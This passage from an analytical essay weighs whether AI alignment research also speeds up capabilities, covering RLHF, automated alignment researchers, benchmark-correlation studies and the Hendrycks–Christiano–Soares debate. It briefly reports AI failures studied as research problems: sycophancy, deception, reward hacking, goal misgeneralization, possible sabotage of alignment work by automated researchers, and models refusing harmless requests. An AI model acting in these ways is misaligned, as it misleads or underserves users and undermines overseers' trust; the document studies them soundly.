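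But Christiano himself raised an objection to this version. The head start was valuable mainly because it let researchers begin on methods such as debate. He had expected these to start working with fairly small models, but they needed models about 100 times larger than he had expected. Most of the follow-up work didn't go well even with GPT-3. He considered this the most compelling argument that his work had little impact, since his team could have worked on something else and waited for others to build RLHF.

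His claim that imitation worked nearly as well helps his case more, because it implies that RLHF did less harm without similarly reducing its benefit. RLHF only needs people to recognise a good answer, so it prepares them better than imitation does for supervising an AI that does things they can't. But the claim works only if imitation would also have prevented ChatGPT's worst answers, and the evidence from Bing, though weak, suggests it would not have.

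### Reinforcement learning in reasoning models

Developers later used reinforcement learning to train reasoning models, which neither Christiano nor Habryka discussed. This later use could make the spillover from RLHF larger than Habryka estimated. Christiano's team and its successors had to build infrastructure for training large language models with reinforcement learning, and their experience may have helped OpenAI train reasoning models sooner.

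But reinforcement learning is decades older than RLHF, and reasoning models don't need the part that alignment researchers added. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero using only automatic checks. A laboratory that had never tried RLHF could have done the same once it had a strong enough base model. Estimating how much RLHF contributed would require knowing how much code and expertise the developers of reasoning models took from it, and how long they would have needed to build these from scratch.

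### Interpretability and model design

Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside a model. If they find which internal mechanisms make a model good at a task, designers could build those mechanisms in deliberately.

Interpretability research has contributed to a new model design in at least one published case. Anthropic's interpretability researchers had described "induction heads", parts of a transformer (the standard design for language models) that continue a repeated pattern. If a text contains "Mrs Dalloway" and later "Mrs" again, an induction head helps the model predict "Dalloway". In 2022, a Stanford-led team used a test of this ability to find out why a rival design, the state space model, was worse at language, and credited the induction-head research when explaining the test. Existing state space models did badly on the test, so the team designed a new layer,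 H3, that could handle such patterns. A small model that combined H3 with two ordinary transformer layers predicted text slightly better than a transformer of the same size.

Only part of this design came from interpretability. The researchers also relied on an older test of memory from outside alignment research. A good engineer might have found the weakness without knowing about induction heads. It's unclear how much the result helped the strongest commercial models, since companies publish little about their designs.

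The biggest changes in language models came from outside alignment research. When a commenter claimed that GPT began as an alignment strategy, Christiano replied that ordinary researchers working on language at Google invented the transformer, and that Alec Radford at OpenAI introduced the pretraining method behind GPT for reasons unrelated to alignment.

### Tools for judging difficult work

A tool for telling good work from bad can also provide a reward for training. The reward model in RLHF is an example, and DeepSeek later used reward models to train R1 on tasks such as writing.

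DeepSeek trained its helpfulness reward model on comparisons made by an AI. Anthropic had published a similar method in 2022, which used an AI's judgements to train another model to be harmless. The similarity doesn't prove that DeepSeek got the idea from Anthropic, but a method of this kind clearly works for usefulness as well as for safety.

Alignment researchers also want to supervise models on tasks that people can't judge well. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, studied a version of this problem at Anthropic earlier in 2026. A weak model labels the training data for a stronger one, and the aim is for the strong model to do as well as if its labels had all been correct. They measured success as

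(score − weak model's score) / (score with correct labels − weak model's score)

If the weak model scores 60 and the strong model would score 80 with correct labels, a method that brings the strong model to 75 has recovered 75% of the gap.

A general solution would be a major advance in capabilities. Even developers who didn't care about alignment could use it to train models on any task where good feedback is scarce, including scientific research and business strategy.

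Wen and colleagues had nine AI agents look for methods, using models with 0.5 and 4 billion parameters that had to judge which of two chat answers was better. The agents' best method recovered 97% of the gap after five days. Two of the human researchers had recovered 23% after a week of adjusting earlier methods.

The work was much less successful on a commercial model. When Wen and colleagues tried another of the agents' best methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using data about which answers people found more helpful, the score rose by only 0.5 points, which could have been chance. They suspect they didn't get clear enough judgements from the model before training, so a better attempt might work. They have shown how research on oversight could improve a commercial model, but not yet that it has.

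### Automated researchers

The agents may be more useful for capabilities than the methods they found. Leike hopes to have AI systems do alignment research, but in 2022 he acknowledged that experimental alignment researchers spend most of their time on the same kind of work as other machine-learning researchers. By the time AI can contribute much to alignment, it may therefore already be automating capabilities research. When OpenAI announced such a plan in 2023, *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce* objected that a human-level automated alignment researcher would also be a human-level capabilities researcher.

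*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested AI agents on ten alignment problems, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and reward hacking. For each problem, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 read earlier research, proposed training methods and wrote the code. Each method had about 30 minutes on one GPU to train a model with 2 to 7 billion parameters. A separate program scored the result, and the agents used the scores to choose what to try next.

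Chen and colleagues scored each method by how much of the gap to perfect performance it closed on each of three to five safety benchmarks. They combined these figures with a geometric mean, which rewards balanced improvement. A method that closes 80% of the gap on one benchmark and 20% on another scores √(0.8 × 0.2) = 40%, compared with 50% for an ordinary average. They rejected any method that clearly lowered the model's scores in mathematics, exam knowledge or following instructions.

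The best methods reduced all ten problems. They also worked on benchmarks the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. On the seven problems for which human researchers had proposed methods, the agents overtook the best human proposal after 6.4 hours on average. This comparison favors the agents, because they could learn from roughly 150 scored attempts while the humans had to submit their ideas without testing them. But the agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human researcher, so a company can afford many attempts.

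Very little of this process is specific to alignment. Capabilities researchers also read papers, write training code and learn from failed experiments. The program that scores the models already tests their general abilities, and the agents are only forbidden to lower those scores. A developer could instead reward the agents for raising them. Anthropic has published the code so that others can use it to align their own models, but they could also adapt it to make those models more capable.

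Chen and colleagues didn't test the agents on capabilities research, so it's unclear how well the agents would do at it. Their alignment task may have been easier, because a small model can often learn to stop flattering users from a little training on its own better answers. Making the same model much better at mathematics in 30 minutes, without a stronger model to learn from, would probably be harder. The agents also mostly refined published methods. On sycophancy, for instance, 98% of their proposals were versions of the same technique.

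In another experiment, closer to commercial development, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours designing training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. Its best solution used around 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The early version had already had some alignment training, and Chen and colleagues measured only the ten problems they were trying to fix. Still, if a weaker model could improve a stronger one's capabilities with as little time and data, AI development would speed up considerably.

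### Which kind of research automation would speed up more

Automation could help both alignment and capabilities research, but not equally. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) warns that capabilities might then advance faster than the safeguards they require.

*Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* tries to predict whether automation would help safety or capabilities research more. Its author scored five areas of each from 1 to 10 on seven factors, averaging in ratings from AI models. A higher score means automation should help more. The table gives the average for each kind of research, and the last column shows how much each factor contributes to the difference between the weighted totals.

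| Factor | Weight | Safety | Capabilities | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear feedback | 2.5 | 3.43 | 7.50 | +1.18 |
| Limited by labour, not computation | 2.5 | 8.07 | 4.45 | −1.05 |
| Engineering rather than new insight | 1.5 | 4.94 | 7.09 | +0.38 |
| Little risk of sabotage by the AI | 0.4 | 1.20 | 8.60 | +0.34 |
| Commercial incentive | 0.5 | 3.95 | 9.13 | +0.30 |
| Available data | 0.2 | 3.25 | 6.80 | +0.08 |
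| Short tasks | 1.0 | 5.52 | 5.57 | +0.01 |
| Weighted total | | 5.21 | 6.45 | +1.24 |

The forecast predicts that capabilities research will speed up first, mainly because it has clearer feedback. But in the table, the need for computation almost cancels this advantage. An automated researcher can propose a thousand ways to pretrain a large model, but a company can't afford to try them all. Doubling the weight on computation would shrink the difference between the totals from 1.24 to about 0.14. The author spent only about a week on the forecast and was quite unsure of the weights, so it is weak evidence that capabilities would benefit more.

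The argument about feedback is convincing even without the scores. Developers can safely measure whether a model has become better at programming, but, as *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* points out, nobody can safely release a misaligned superintelligence to see what it does. Researchers have to use indirect tests, and an AI trained to pass them may learn to produce work that merely looks good.

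Chen and colleagues studied ten problems that all have benchmarks, so this difficulty does not arise in their study. They expect harder problems to appear only in tasks that take days, which would make each experiment slow and expensive. They worry that alignment may then improve more slowly than capabilities.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated research could also mislead people about how much progress they have made. Agents built from the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so agreement among a hundred of them may provide little reassurance. A shared mistake in capabilities research will often show up as a product that doesn't work, but in alignment research it could lead a company to believe that a dangerous model is safe to release.

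## Whether the two kinds of research can be told apart

A funder who wants to pay only for alignment research needs a way to recognise it. The funder could classify a project by the property it improves in an AI system, by the researcher's goal, or by its effect on the world. The example of a chess program is enough to show a problem with each method.

### Classifying by the property improved

Suppose a developer makes a chess program search further ahead, and it wins more games. The change has made the program more capable. If alignment means doing what the user intends, the change has also made it more aligned, because the user wants it to win.

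Defining alignment by what a system tries to do avoids this. The old program was already trying to win, so searching further made it more capable but no more aligned. Now suppose a teacher wants a program that gives beginners a close game. A program that easily beats every beginner is very capable, but it isn't trying to do what the teacher wants, and searching further makes it worse for the teacher's purpose.

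A capable system can therefore pursue the wrong goal, even if nobody intended it to, which is the best reason to keep the distinction. If a developer trains a board-game program only against weak players, the side that captures more pieces will nearly always win, and the program may learn to capture pieces instead of learning to win. It will still capture pieces skilfully against an opponent who sacrifices them to set traps, but it will lose. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that the system's abilities carry over to a new situation but the intended goal does not.

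From the results alone, a spectator couldn't tell this program from one that tries to win but can't see the traps, because an ordinary score depends on both ability and goal. To tell them apart, the developer could set up positions in which one move captures a queen and another wins the game at once. If the program takes the queen, but a few training examples are enough to make it choose the winning move, it probably could already find that move but wasn't trying to win.

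The distinction between alignment and capabilities works reasonably well for AI systems but less well for research. In *Defining alignment research* (2024), Richard Ngo argues that alignment and capabilities are primarily properties of AIs. Faster chips clearly add to capabilities, but many methods, such as RLHF, change both properties.

### Classifying by purpose

*What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) argues that a research project belongs to AI safety, a broader field than alignment, if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI systems.

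Suppose two developers write the same improvement to the chess program's search, one to win a tournament and the other to study how a weak player could supervise a much stronger program. On this account, only the second is doing safety research, although anyone could use either developer's code to build a stronger program.

A researcher's purpose helps predict what they will do next, such as which side effects they will test for and whether they will withhold a dangerous result. But it is easy to claim a good purpose. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) use the term for presenting capability improvements as progress on safety. They describe three ways it happens: people assume that anything from a safety team is safety research, companies want to look responsible, and researchers want grants.

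TW123, writing on the EA Forum, suspects that people arguing about whether something is alignment or capabilities research often really want to know whether the researcher is a good person for doing it. If so, establishing the purpose of the research may settle their argument without showing whether it is dangerous.

### Why effects are hard to use

Classifying research by its effects seems to address what people care about, but the developer can't know those effects when deciding whether to do the work. The improved search is harmless if it only makes chess more fun, and it advances capabilities if another laboratory uses it to build agents that plan better.

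Ngo gives three reasons why we can't classify research as alignment or capabilities by its effects. The first is that important discoveries often turn out to be useful well outside the area they came from. Darwin studied barnacles and finches and arrived at principles that apply to all life. A breakthrough in understanding neural networks would probably also have many uses, including some that its discoverers didn't want.

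Alignment researchers also disagree about which effects are good. Someone who thinks alignment is extremely difficult may consider most existing alignment research useless or harmful, as Yudkowsky does. Christiano, who is more hopeful, has defended work on RLHF. The two could agree on all of a project's effects and still classify it differently.

Finally, most machine-learning research improves performance in a fairly narrow area and is unlikely to bring general AI much closer. Ngo calls this applications research and counts it as neither alignment nor capabilities. This affects Christiano's argument that safety researchers contribute little to capabilities because there are so few of them. In the earlier example, 2% of AI researchers worked on safety, each contributing a quarter as much as a capabilities researcher, for about 0.5% of progress. If 80% of AI researchers actually work on applications,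 only 18% work on capabilities, and the safety researchers' share becomes

(2 × 0.25) / (18 + 2 × 0.25) ≈ 2.7%

This is still small, but it is five times as large.

### Ngo's definition

Ngo proposes classifying research by how it is done. One question is whether it concentrates on a model's average performance or on its worst behaviour, which may be very rare. The other is whether it tries to make something work, to describe how models behave, or to understand the thinking that produces the behaviour. His examples are:

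| Approach | Average case | Intermediate | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Scaling | RLHF | Adversarial robustness |
| Science of behaviour | Optimization science | Scalable oversight | AI control |
| Science of cognition | Concept-based interpretability | Mechanistic interpretability | Agent foundations |

Adversarial robustness means resisting inputs designed to make a model fail. Scalable oversight means supervising AI on work that people can't judge unaided, and AI control means preventing harm even if the AI is misaligned. Agent foundations is the mathematical theory of systems that pursue goals.

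Ngo defines alignment research as work near the bottom right of the table and capabilities research as work near the top left, with a spectrum between them. Making the chess program win more games is average-case engineering, so it falls at the capabilities end. Working out why it makes a disastrous move once in a million games is much closer to alignment.

This criterion is easier to apply than a forecast of effects, because a funder can see from a proposal what the researchers plan to study. It also fits the worry about capable systems with wrong goals, since a model's average behaviour may look fine even if it is pursuing a goal that would cause trouble only in rare situations.

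But research that focuses on bad behaviour can also make a product viable. Habryka, for example, thought RLHF was commercially valuable largely because it prevented a chatbot's worst answers. A commenter on *Defining alignment research* agreed that much research is inevitably dual-use but argued that the two ends of the spectrum still differ, because work at the capabilities end is often enough to advance capabilities and unlikely to be enough to solve alignment. This is a good reason to prefer work at the alignment end, though such work can also advance capabilities.

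### Measuring the overlap

Ren and colleagues thought arguments like these were a poor way to decide what counts as safety research. They proposed measuring whether models that score high on capability benchmarks also score high on safety benchmarks. If they do, a developer can raise a "safety" score just by building a bigger model.

They began with a table with a row for each model and a column for each of 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They rescaled every column to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that a benchmark with widely spread scores wouldn't dominate.

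They then used principal component analysis to combine the 12 columns into one number per model. The first principal component is the set of weights, with squares adding up to 1, that makes the combined scores differ as much as possible between models. A benchmark that rises and falls with the others gets a larger weight. A model's capabilities score is the weighted sum of its rescaled scores.

An invented example with five models and two capability benchmarks shows how this works:

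| Model | Mathematics | Exams | Capabilities score | Truthfulness | Resisting flattery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 45 | −1.8 | 50 | 70 |
| B | 30 | 55 | −0.8 | 58 | 75 |
| C | 40 | 50 | −0.5 | 55 | 60 |
| D | 50 | 70 | 1.0 | 70 | 65 |
| E | 60 | 80 | 2.1 | 66 | 50 |

Model A's mathematics score is 1.41 standard deviations below the mean, and its exam score is 1.15 below. With two positively correlated benchmarks, both weights are always 1/√2, so its capabilities score is

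(−1.41 − 1.15) / √2 ≈ −1.8

The last step compares rankings. Spearman's rank correlation is

1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. From weakest to strongest, the models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capabilities and 1, 3, 2, 5, 4 on truthfulness. The squared differences add up to 4, so the correlation is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8, or 80%. On resisting flattery they rank 4, 5, 2, 3, 1. The squared differences add up to 36, and the correlation is −80%. In this example, more capable models are more truthful but also more likely to flatter.

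### The 2024 results

Ren and colleagues applied this method to 26 openly available chat models, the strongest of which were Mixtral 8x22B and Llama 3 70B. The first principal component captured 70.8% of the variation in the 12 capability scores, so a single number summarized each model's scores fairly well.

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 40% as low. The table gives some of their results for chat models. A higher score always means safer.

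| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capabilities (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising moral considerations | 82.2 |
| TruthfulQA (multiple choice) | Avoiding popular misconceptions | 81.2 |
| MT-Bench | Conversation, scored by an AI judge | 78.7 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 77.7 |
| Chatbot Arena | Which of two answers users prefer | 62.1 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Social stereotypes | 28.5 |
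| RuLES Red Team | Keeping to rules under pressure | 16.1 |
| HarmBench with human-written jailbreaks | Resisting tricks to get harmful help | −31.4 |
| MACHIAVELLI (utility score) | Power-seeking in text adventures | −49.9 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −66.8 |
| WMDP (biology) | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −87.5 |

Ren and colleagues found that about half of the safety benchmarks they studied were highly correlated with capabilities. They concluded that many of the distinctions people draw between capabilities and alignment with human preferences make no difference in practice. One of the arguments they list as dubious is that alignment is about "aimability" (how easily people can direct an AI towards a goal) rather than what the AI can do.

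The results don't support going that far. They show that MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena are poor tests of aimability, which is unsurprising, since people prefer correct answers as well as answers that address their request. Ren and colleagues say that if dangerous alignment failures persist in more capable models, current alignment benchmarks don't capture them.

Their other results fit the distinction quite well. ETHICS tests whether a model knows what is right, and scores on it rise with capability. The sycophancy test measures what a model tends to do, and more capable models did worse on it. We would expect this if a model can become more capable without its aims improving. Ren and colleagues note this difference between knowledge and tendencies, but warn against relying on it without measuring each benchmark.

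The claim about half of the benchmarks also depends on which benchmarks were chosen. GPQA counts as a safety benchmark here because its creators hoped researchers would use it in scalable oversight experiments. Huang and colleagues used the same questions to measure reasoning. An oversight experiment might test how much a method helps a non-expert find the right answer, which a model's unaided score doesn't measure. GPQA's high correlation with capability therefore doesn't show that oversight methods merely add capability.

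### What a correlation leaves out

A benchmark can track capabilities across models and still respond strongly to alignment training, so the correlation doesn't show what a particular technique does to one model. Across Ren and colleagues' chat models, TruthfulQA scores for answers that were both true and informative had a 73% correlation with capabilities. Yet OpenAI's post-training tripled GPT-3's share of such answers without a larger pretraining run.

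Critics also pointed out that newer models tend to be more capable and to have had more safety training. Suppose three old models have capabilities scores of 1, 2 and 3 and safety scores of 40, 41 and 39. Three new ones have capabilities scores of 4, 5 and 6 and, because of better safety training, safety scores of 70, 71 and 69. The rank correlation across all six is 66%, even though greater capability did not improve safety. Within each generation, the correlation is −50%.

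Ren and colleagues' results for 27 base models help test this explanation, because base models haven't had safety training after pretraining. The correlations with capability were still 70% for ETHICS and TruthfulQA and 64% for MT-Bench, so safety training can't be the main reason for them.

Whether a model is a base model or a chat model does seem to matter for jailbreaks. The correlation between capability and resistance to human-written jailbreaks was −79% for base models but only −31% for chat models. More capable base models were much more likely to give harmful help, and post-training presumably weakened that pattern. If developers removed knowledge about weapons from their best models, the strong negative correlation for WMDP could likewise shrink or reverse. A developer could also change a benchmark's correlation by choosing which models to include. Ren and colleagues accept that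 correlations can change, and recommend rechecking them as training methods develop.

Ren and colleagues also note that a low correlation with capabilities doesn't make a benchmark good. A benchmark that scored models at random would have a correlation near zero. Scores on MACHIAVELLI differed little between models, so its correlation is based on ranking models that behaved much alike.

How a benchmark scores answers can matter as much as its subject. On TruthfulQA, the correlation for chat models was 81% with multiple-choice questions. It was only 33% when the models wrote their own answers and were scored on truthfulness alone, because a weak model can avoid saying anything false by replying that it has no comment. The correlation rose to 73% when answers also had to be informative.

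### Studies of newer models

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) repeated this kind of analysis in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, using 53 models and 56 benchmarks, 39 of them for safety. They grouped the benchmarks by what each was supposed to measure and checked whether those in the same group ranked models similarly. They dropped eight because of saturated scores or formatting problems and compared the other 48.

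Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with other benchmarks in their own group. The general pattern held for models released both before and after October 2024, so it isn't limited to the models Ren and colleagues studied.

For example, accuracy on BBQ, a test of bias, correlated more closely with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks. A typical question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model might answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons poorly.

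Refusal was an exception. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, and the two kinds of benchmark were clearly distinct. A developer can't expect to fix both compliance with harmful requests and refusal of harmless ones just by making the model refuse more.

Desai and colleagues also found that scoring format was a better predictor than subject of which benchmarks agreed. Benchmarks that use an AI judge to mark written answers tended to rank models similarly, whatever they tested. Some of the agreement between "safety" and "capability" scores may therefore come from a shared format. This makes the MT-Bench result more convincing, since MT-Bench uses an AI judge and most of Ren and colleagues' capability benchmarks don't. It also makes the multiple-choice result for TruthfulQA less convincing.

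Studies of AI agents are less consistent. *PropensityBench* (2025) measured how prone models are to unsafe behaviour and found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and a model's rating on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), the best-known leaderboard. *PropensityBench* treats that rating as a measure of capability, while Ren and colleagues treated it as a measure of alignment.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran four agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. In one of them, R-Judge, a model reads records of what agents did and labels each as safe or unsafe. Scores on the MMLU exam questions had a correlation of 0.76 with R-Judge's usual score, F1, but only 0.16 with the share of harmless records that a model recognised as harmless.

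F1 combines the share of unsafe records a model catches with the share of its warnings that are right. A program that always answers "unsafe" catches all of them, and 52.7% of its warnings are right, since that is the share of unsafe records. Its score is

2 × 0.527 × 1 / (0.527 + 1) ≈ 0.69

This beat five of the 21 models that gave usable answers, all of which could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. Something other than safety or capability can therefore raise a safety score.

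Small samples can also mislead. With seven models, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between recognising harmless records and refusing or failing to carry out harmful tasks, which looked like a trade-off. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. Ren and colleagues used 26 models, but many came from the same few families, so they provide less independent evidence than 26 unrelated models would.

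Wang and colleagues also found that models with similar capability scores differed in safety depending on who made them. For instance, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and Mistral's Mixtral 8x22B both answered about 33% of GPQA questions correctly. On AgentHarm, which gives agents harmful tasks to carry out, Haiku scored 0.81 for safety and Mixtral 0.24. The researchers call their analysis exploratory, and it can't show why the models differ. But such a large gap between models of similar ability would be hard to explain if safety were the same thing as capability.

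### Testing a technique directly

To measure what a technique adds, researchers have to train copies of the same model with and without it and test both for safety and capability. None of these later studies does this, though Niu and colleagues' projection experiment comes close. Their training made Llama 3 8B comply with far fewer harmful requests while its average capability score fell slightly, so greater capability can't explain the gain in safety.

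The comparison is harder when both scores rise. Suppose ordinary training raises a safety score by 1.5 points for every point of capability it adds. One technique raises safety by 20 points and leaves capability unchanged. Another raises safety by 20 and capability by 10. Subtracting the safety gain that the extra capability would have brought anyway gives

20 − 1.5 × 0 = 20 for the first technique
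20 − 1.5 × 10 = 5 for the second

Both could appear in a company's announcement as a 20-point improvement in safety. (The numbers are invented, and in practice the 1.5 would be hard to estimate.)

Ren and colleagues doubt that a rule requiring researchers to compare copies of the same model would last. Early research on how well image models handle blurred or damaged pictures used scores that controlled for general ability, but later researchers gradually stopped using them. Ren and colleagues would rather build the control into the benchmark, as can be done when measuring calibration.

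The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, averages the squared difference between a model's confidence and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. If a model is always 70% confident and is right 70% of the time, its Brier score is

0.7 × (0.7 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.7 − 0)² = 0.21

On the Brier score, where lower is better, a model that is always 95% confident and right 95% of the time scores about 0.05. A less accurate model scores worse even if it is also perfectly calibrated. Root-mean-square calibration error measures only the gap between confidence and accuracy, so it gives both models a perfect 0. On MMLU, the correlation with accuracy was 95.5% for the Brier score and 20.1% for calibration error. Calibration error is the better measure of whether a model's confidence is justified because it separates that from the model's accuracy.

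Even a well-designed test covers only the model in the experiment. Anthropic's description of induction heads didn't itself make any model safer or more capable, so comparing models before and after would have found no effect. But another team later drew on that research to design a better layer for language models.

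## Whether to do alignment research that also advances capabilities

Most people in this debate accept that some alignment research speeds up AI development. They disagree about how much harm a speed-up does and whether researchers can judge their own projects fairly. Some advise avoiding any gain in general capabilities, while others would look for alignment methods that also improve them.

### A rule against capability gains

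In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) argue for avoiding alignment research that also advances capabilities. They start from the claim that greater intelligence can make a system safer, because it makes fewer mistakes, or more dangerous, because it can do more damage if it has bad goals or a malicious user. They point out that a person can be knowledgeable and quick-witted without being honest or kind.

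If a safety method also makes a model more intelligent, its overall effect on safety is unclear. Hendrycks and Mazeika call this side effect a capabilities externality. They ask researchers to measure a method's effect on both general capabilities and safety, and to show that it improves the balance between them. They also suggest a stricter rule of aiming for no gain in general capabilities.

Hendrycks and Mazeika give the example of anomaly detection, which means identifying inputs that are unlike anything in a model's training data. Image models that classify ordinary photographs more accurately also tend to detect anomalies better. Raising a model's accuracy will therefore improve its anomaly detection too, but only by as much as the gain in accuracy would predict. Other methods improve detection with little change in accuracy, and they want safety researchers to work on those methods.

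They also use the rule to narrow broader goals. Making a model more truthful can mean making it more accurate, better calibrated or more honest. Accuracy is a capability, so they recommend working on calibration and honesty. They are wary of training models on what users prefer, because users prefer smarter models.

One objection is that some safety problems appear only in more capable systems, so safety researchers have to build those systems to study them. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that researchers can already work on many neglected problems, and that other people will advance capabilities anyway, so safety researchers can wait and study the results. *Pragmatic AI Safety*, a series of posts that Hendrycks co-wrote, makes minimal capabilities externalities one of its three pillars.

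### What the rule would cost

In early 2023, Christiano and Hendrycks argued about the rule in the comments on *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that progress on capabilities had also helped make systems safer. Christiano disagreed, at least about AI systems that try to cause harm. He argued that what matters is how safe a system is once it is capable enough to be dangerous, and that reaching that point sooner doesn't make it safer.

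But Christiano also thought it would be a bad idea to avoid all safety work that improves capabilities. He believed researchers would give up realistic approaches to safety in return for small delays. He compared a project that produces 1 unit of safety and no capabilities with one that produces 10 units of safety and 1 of capabilities, where each unit takes about the same amount of work to discover. Judged by the ratio of safety to capabilities, the first project is infinitely better. Christiano preferred the second, and proposed judging projects by

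safety progress − X × acceleration of AI

where X is how much safety progress it would take to make up for one unit of acceleration. The projects then score 1 and 10 − X, so the second is better unless X is more than 9.

He also estimated that if 10% of AI researchers worked on safety without worrying about advancing capabilities, they would speed up overall progress by less than 1%. He expected that even adding 10% more capabilities researchers would speed it up by only about 3%, because they would get in one another's way and wouldn't have more computation.

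*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* argues that AI progress is roughly exponential in its early stages, so even a slight push now can bring catastrophe much closer, and that many researchers' small pushes add up. Whether this objection is right depends on the kind of push. If capabilities double every year, a discovery that makes all systems 1% more capable brings later milestones forward by log₂(1.01) ≈ 0.014 years, or five days, whenever it is made. If the speed of progress permanently increases by 1%, the time saved grows each year. Ten years of progress would then take 10 / 1.01 ≈ 9.9 years, which is 36 days less.

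Christiano's figure of less than 1% covers all safety researchers combined, so on his estimate they would bring AGI forward by at most about a month per decade. But the figure describes typical safety research, and a few projects may cause most of the harm. Hendrycks gave the example of InstructGPT, which he thought had brought ChatGPT forward and drawn billions of dollars into AI. As described earlier, Habryka's estimates imply that RLHF's role in ChatGPT alone brought AGI forward by at least four to eight weeks.

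Hendrycks accepted that the balance between safety and capabilities is what ultimately matters. But he didn't think researchers should decide by estimating it, because they are uncertain, face commercial pressure and want to believe that their own work is good. Drink-driving laws similarly set a fixed limit because a driver who has been drinking is badly placed to judge whether he can drive safely.

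This worry has some support. *Request stop advancing AI capabilities* addresses people who advance capabilities on purpose, and exempts alignment researchers who do so occasionally and with regret. A commenter replied that no reader would think the request applied to them, because they would all consider themselves exempt.

The two also disagreed about what counts as a capability. Hendrycks said most research on adversarial robustness and honesty had no capabilities externalities. Christiano replied that companies hold back products because AI is unreliable and confidently says false things, so fixing either problem would be very valuable commercially. Hendrycks answered that by capabilities he meant general abilities such as reasoning, planning and prediction, which researchers can measure. He agreed that safer systems are more likely to reach the market, but thought this effect was very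 small compared with the effect of working on capabilities directly. He argued that if researchers had to avoid this effect, they would also have to stop discussing AI's dangers in public, since that attracts investment too.

A rule based on measured capabilities is easier to follow, but it misses harm that comes through sales. Habryka, for example, thought RLHF attracted investment by preventing a chatbot's worst answers. The rule would also discourage the search for a general way to supervise AI on tasks that people can't judge. Such a method would add a lot to capabilities, but researchers may not be able to align very capable systems without it.

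Hendrycks acknowledged that researchers might not always meet his standard. Christiano agreed with part of it: he thought safety researchers probably shouldn't build bigger models just to study problems sooner, because most of that work will be just as easy when such models arrive anyway. Hendrycks's strict standard is therefore more convincing when a researcher can choose between two equally promising projects than when nobody has a good alternative to the one that helps capabilities.

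### When calendar time matters more than effort

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of AI, rejects Christiano's sort of calculation for a different reason. Researchers sometimes tell him that their work advances capabilities but advances alignment more. He thinks most such work does more harm than good, because it uses up time that alignment research needs.

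He illustrates this with a simple model in which aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 divide into five-year pieces that people can work on in parallel, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 divide into four 25-year pieces. People can work on these in parallel too, but adding more people to a piece doesn't make it go faster.

Suppose AGI is 26 years away, and a project would complete all 900 person-years of the parallel alignment work but bring AGI forward by two years. That would leave only 24 years for the pieces that take 25, even though the project would do 90% of the alignment work and use up only 8% of the available time. Without the project, there would be time to finish the 25-year pieces, and 180 people could do the parallel work during the same period.

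In this model, alignment succeeds if it passes two tests:

years left ≥ length of the longest piece
researchers × years left ≥ person-years of work left

The table applies them to the same project with different numbers of researchers, and with serial pieces of 25 or 10 years. (With 10-year pieces, the total is 940 person-years.)

| Longest piece | Researchers | Without the project | With the project |
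|---|---|---|---|
| 25 years | 200 | Succeeds | Fails: one year short |
| 25 years | 20 | Fails: 520 of 1,000 person-years | Fails: one year short |
| 10 years | 200 | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| 10 years | 20 | Fails: 520 of 940 person-years | Succeeds |

Soares's conclusion depends on his belief that time is scarcer than labour. The project is disastrous if there are plenty of researchers and the serial work barely fits into the time available, but it prevents failure if researchers are scarce and the serial work is short.

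Soares supports this belief with the history of science. Einstein's general relativity and Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry each took somebody years of rethinking basic concepts. He also thinks that fields often grow up around slightly wrong ideas, and that a new generation has to learn those ideas before anyone can replace them. If alignment has to go through this three times, even many brilliant people won't manage it in five years.

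These examples show that some discoveries take a long time, but they don't show that alignment needs such a discovery. Many methods in use today came from experiments that took months. Soares accepts that research closer to observing how current models behave is easier to divide among researchers, but he doubts that it will be enough.

AI could also shorten the serial work. If a problem would take a person 25 years to think through, an automated researcher that thought ten times as fast would need two and a half. But as described earlier, automated researchers have done best on problems with quick, clear feedback, and a search for new concepts offers little of that.

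### Research that has to wait for advanced systems

Some serial work may be impossible until researchers have a very capable system to study. That work would have to be done between the arrival of the first system advanced enough to study and the arrival of the first dangerous one. For instance, if the useful system arrives in year 22, the dangerous one arrives in year 26, and the work takes five years, it will finish a year too late.

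| Effect of a project | Useful system | Dangerous system | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No project | Year 22 | Year 26 | 4 years |
| Brings both forward equally | Year 20 | Year 24 | 4 years |
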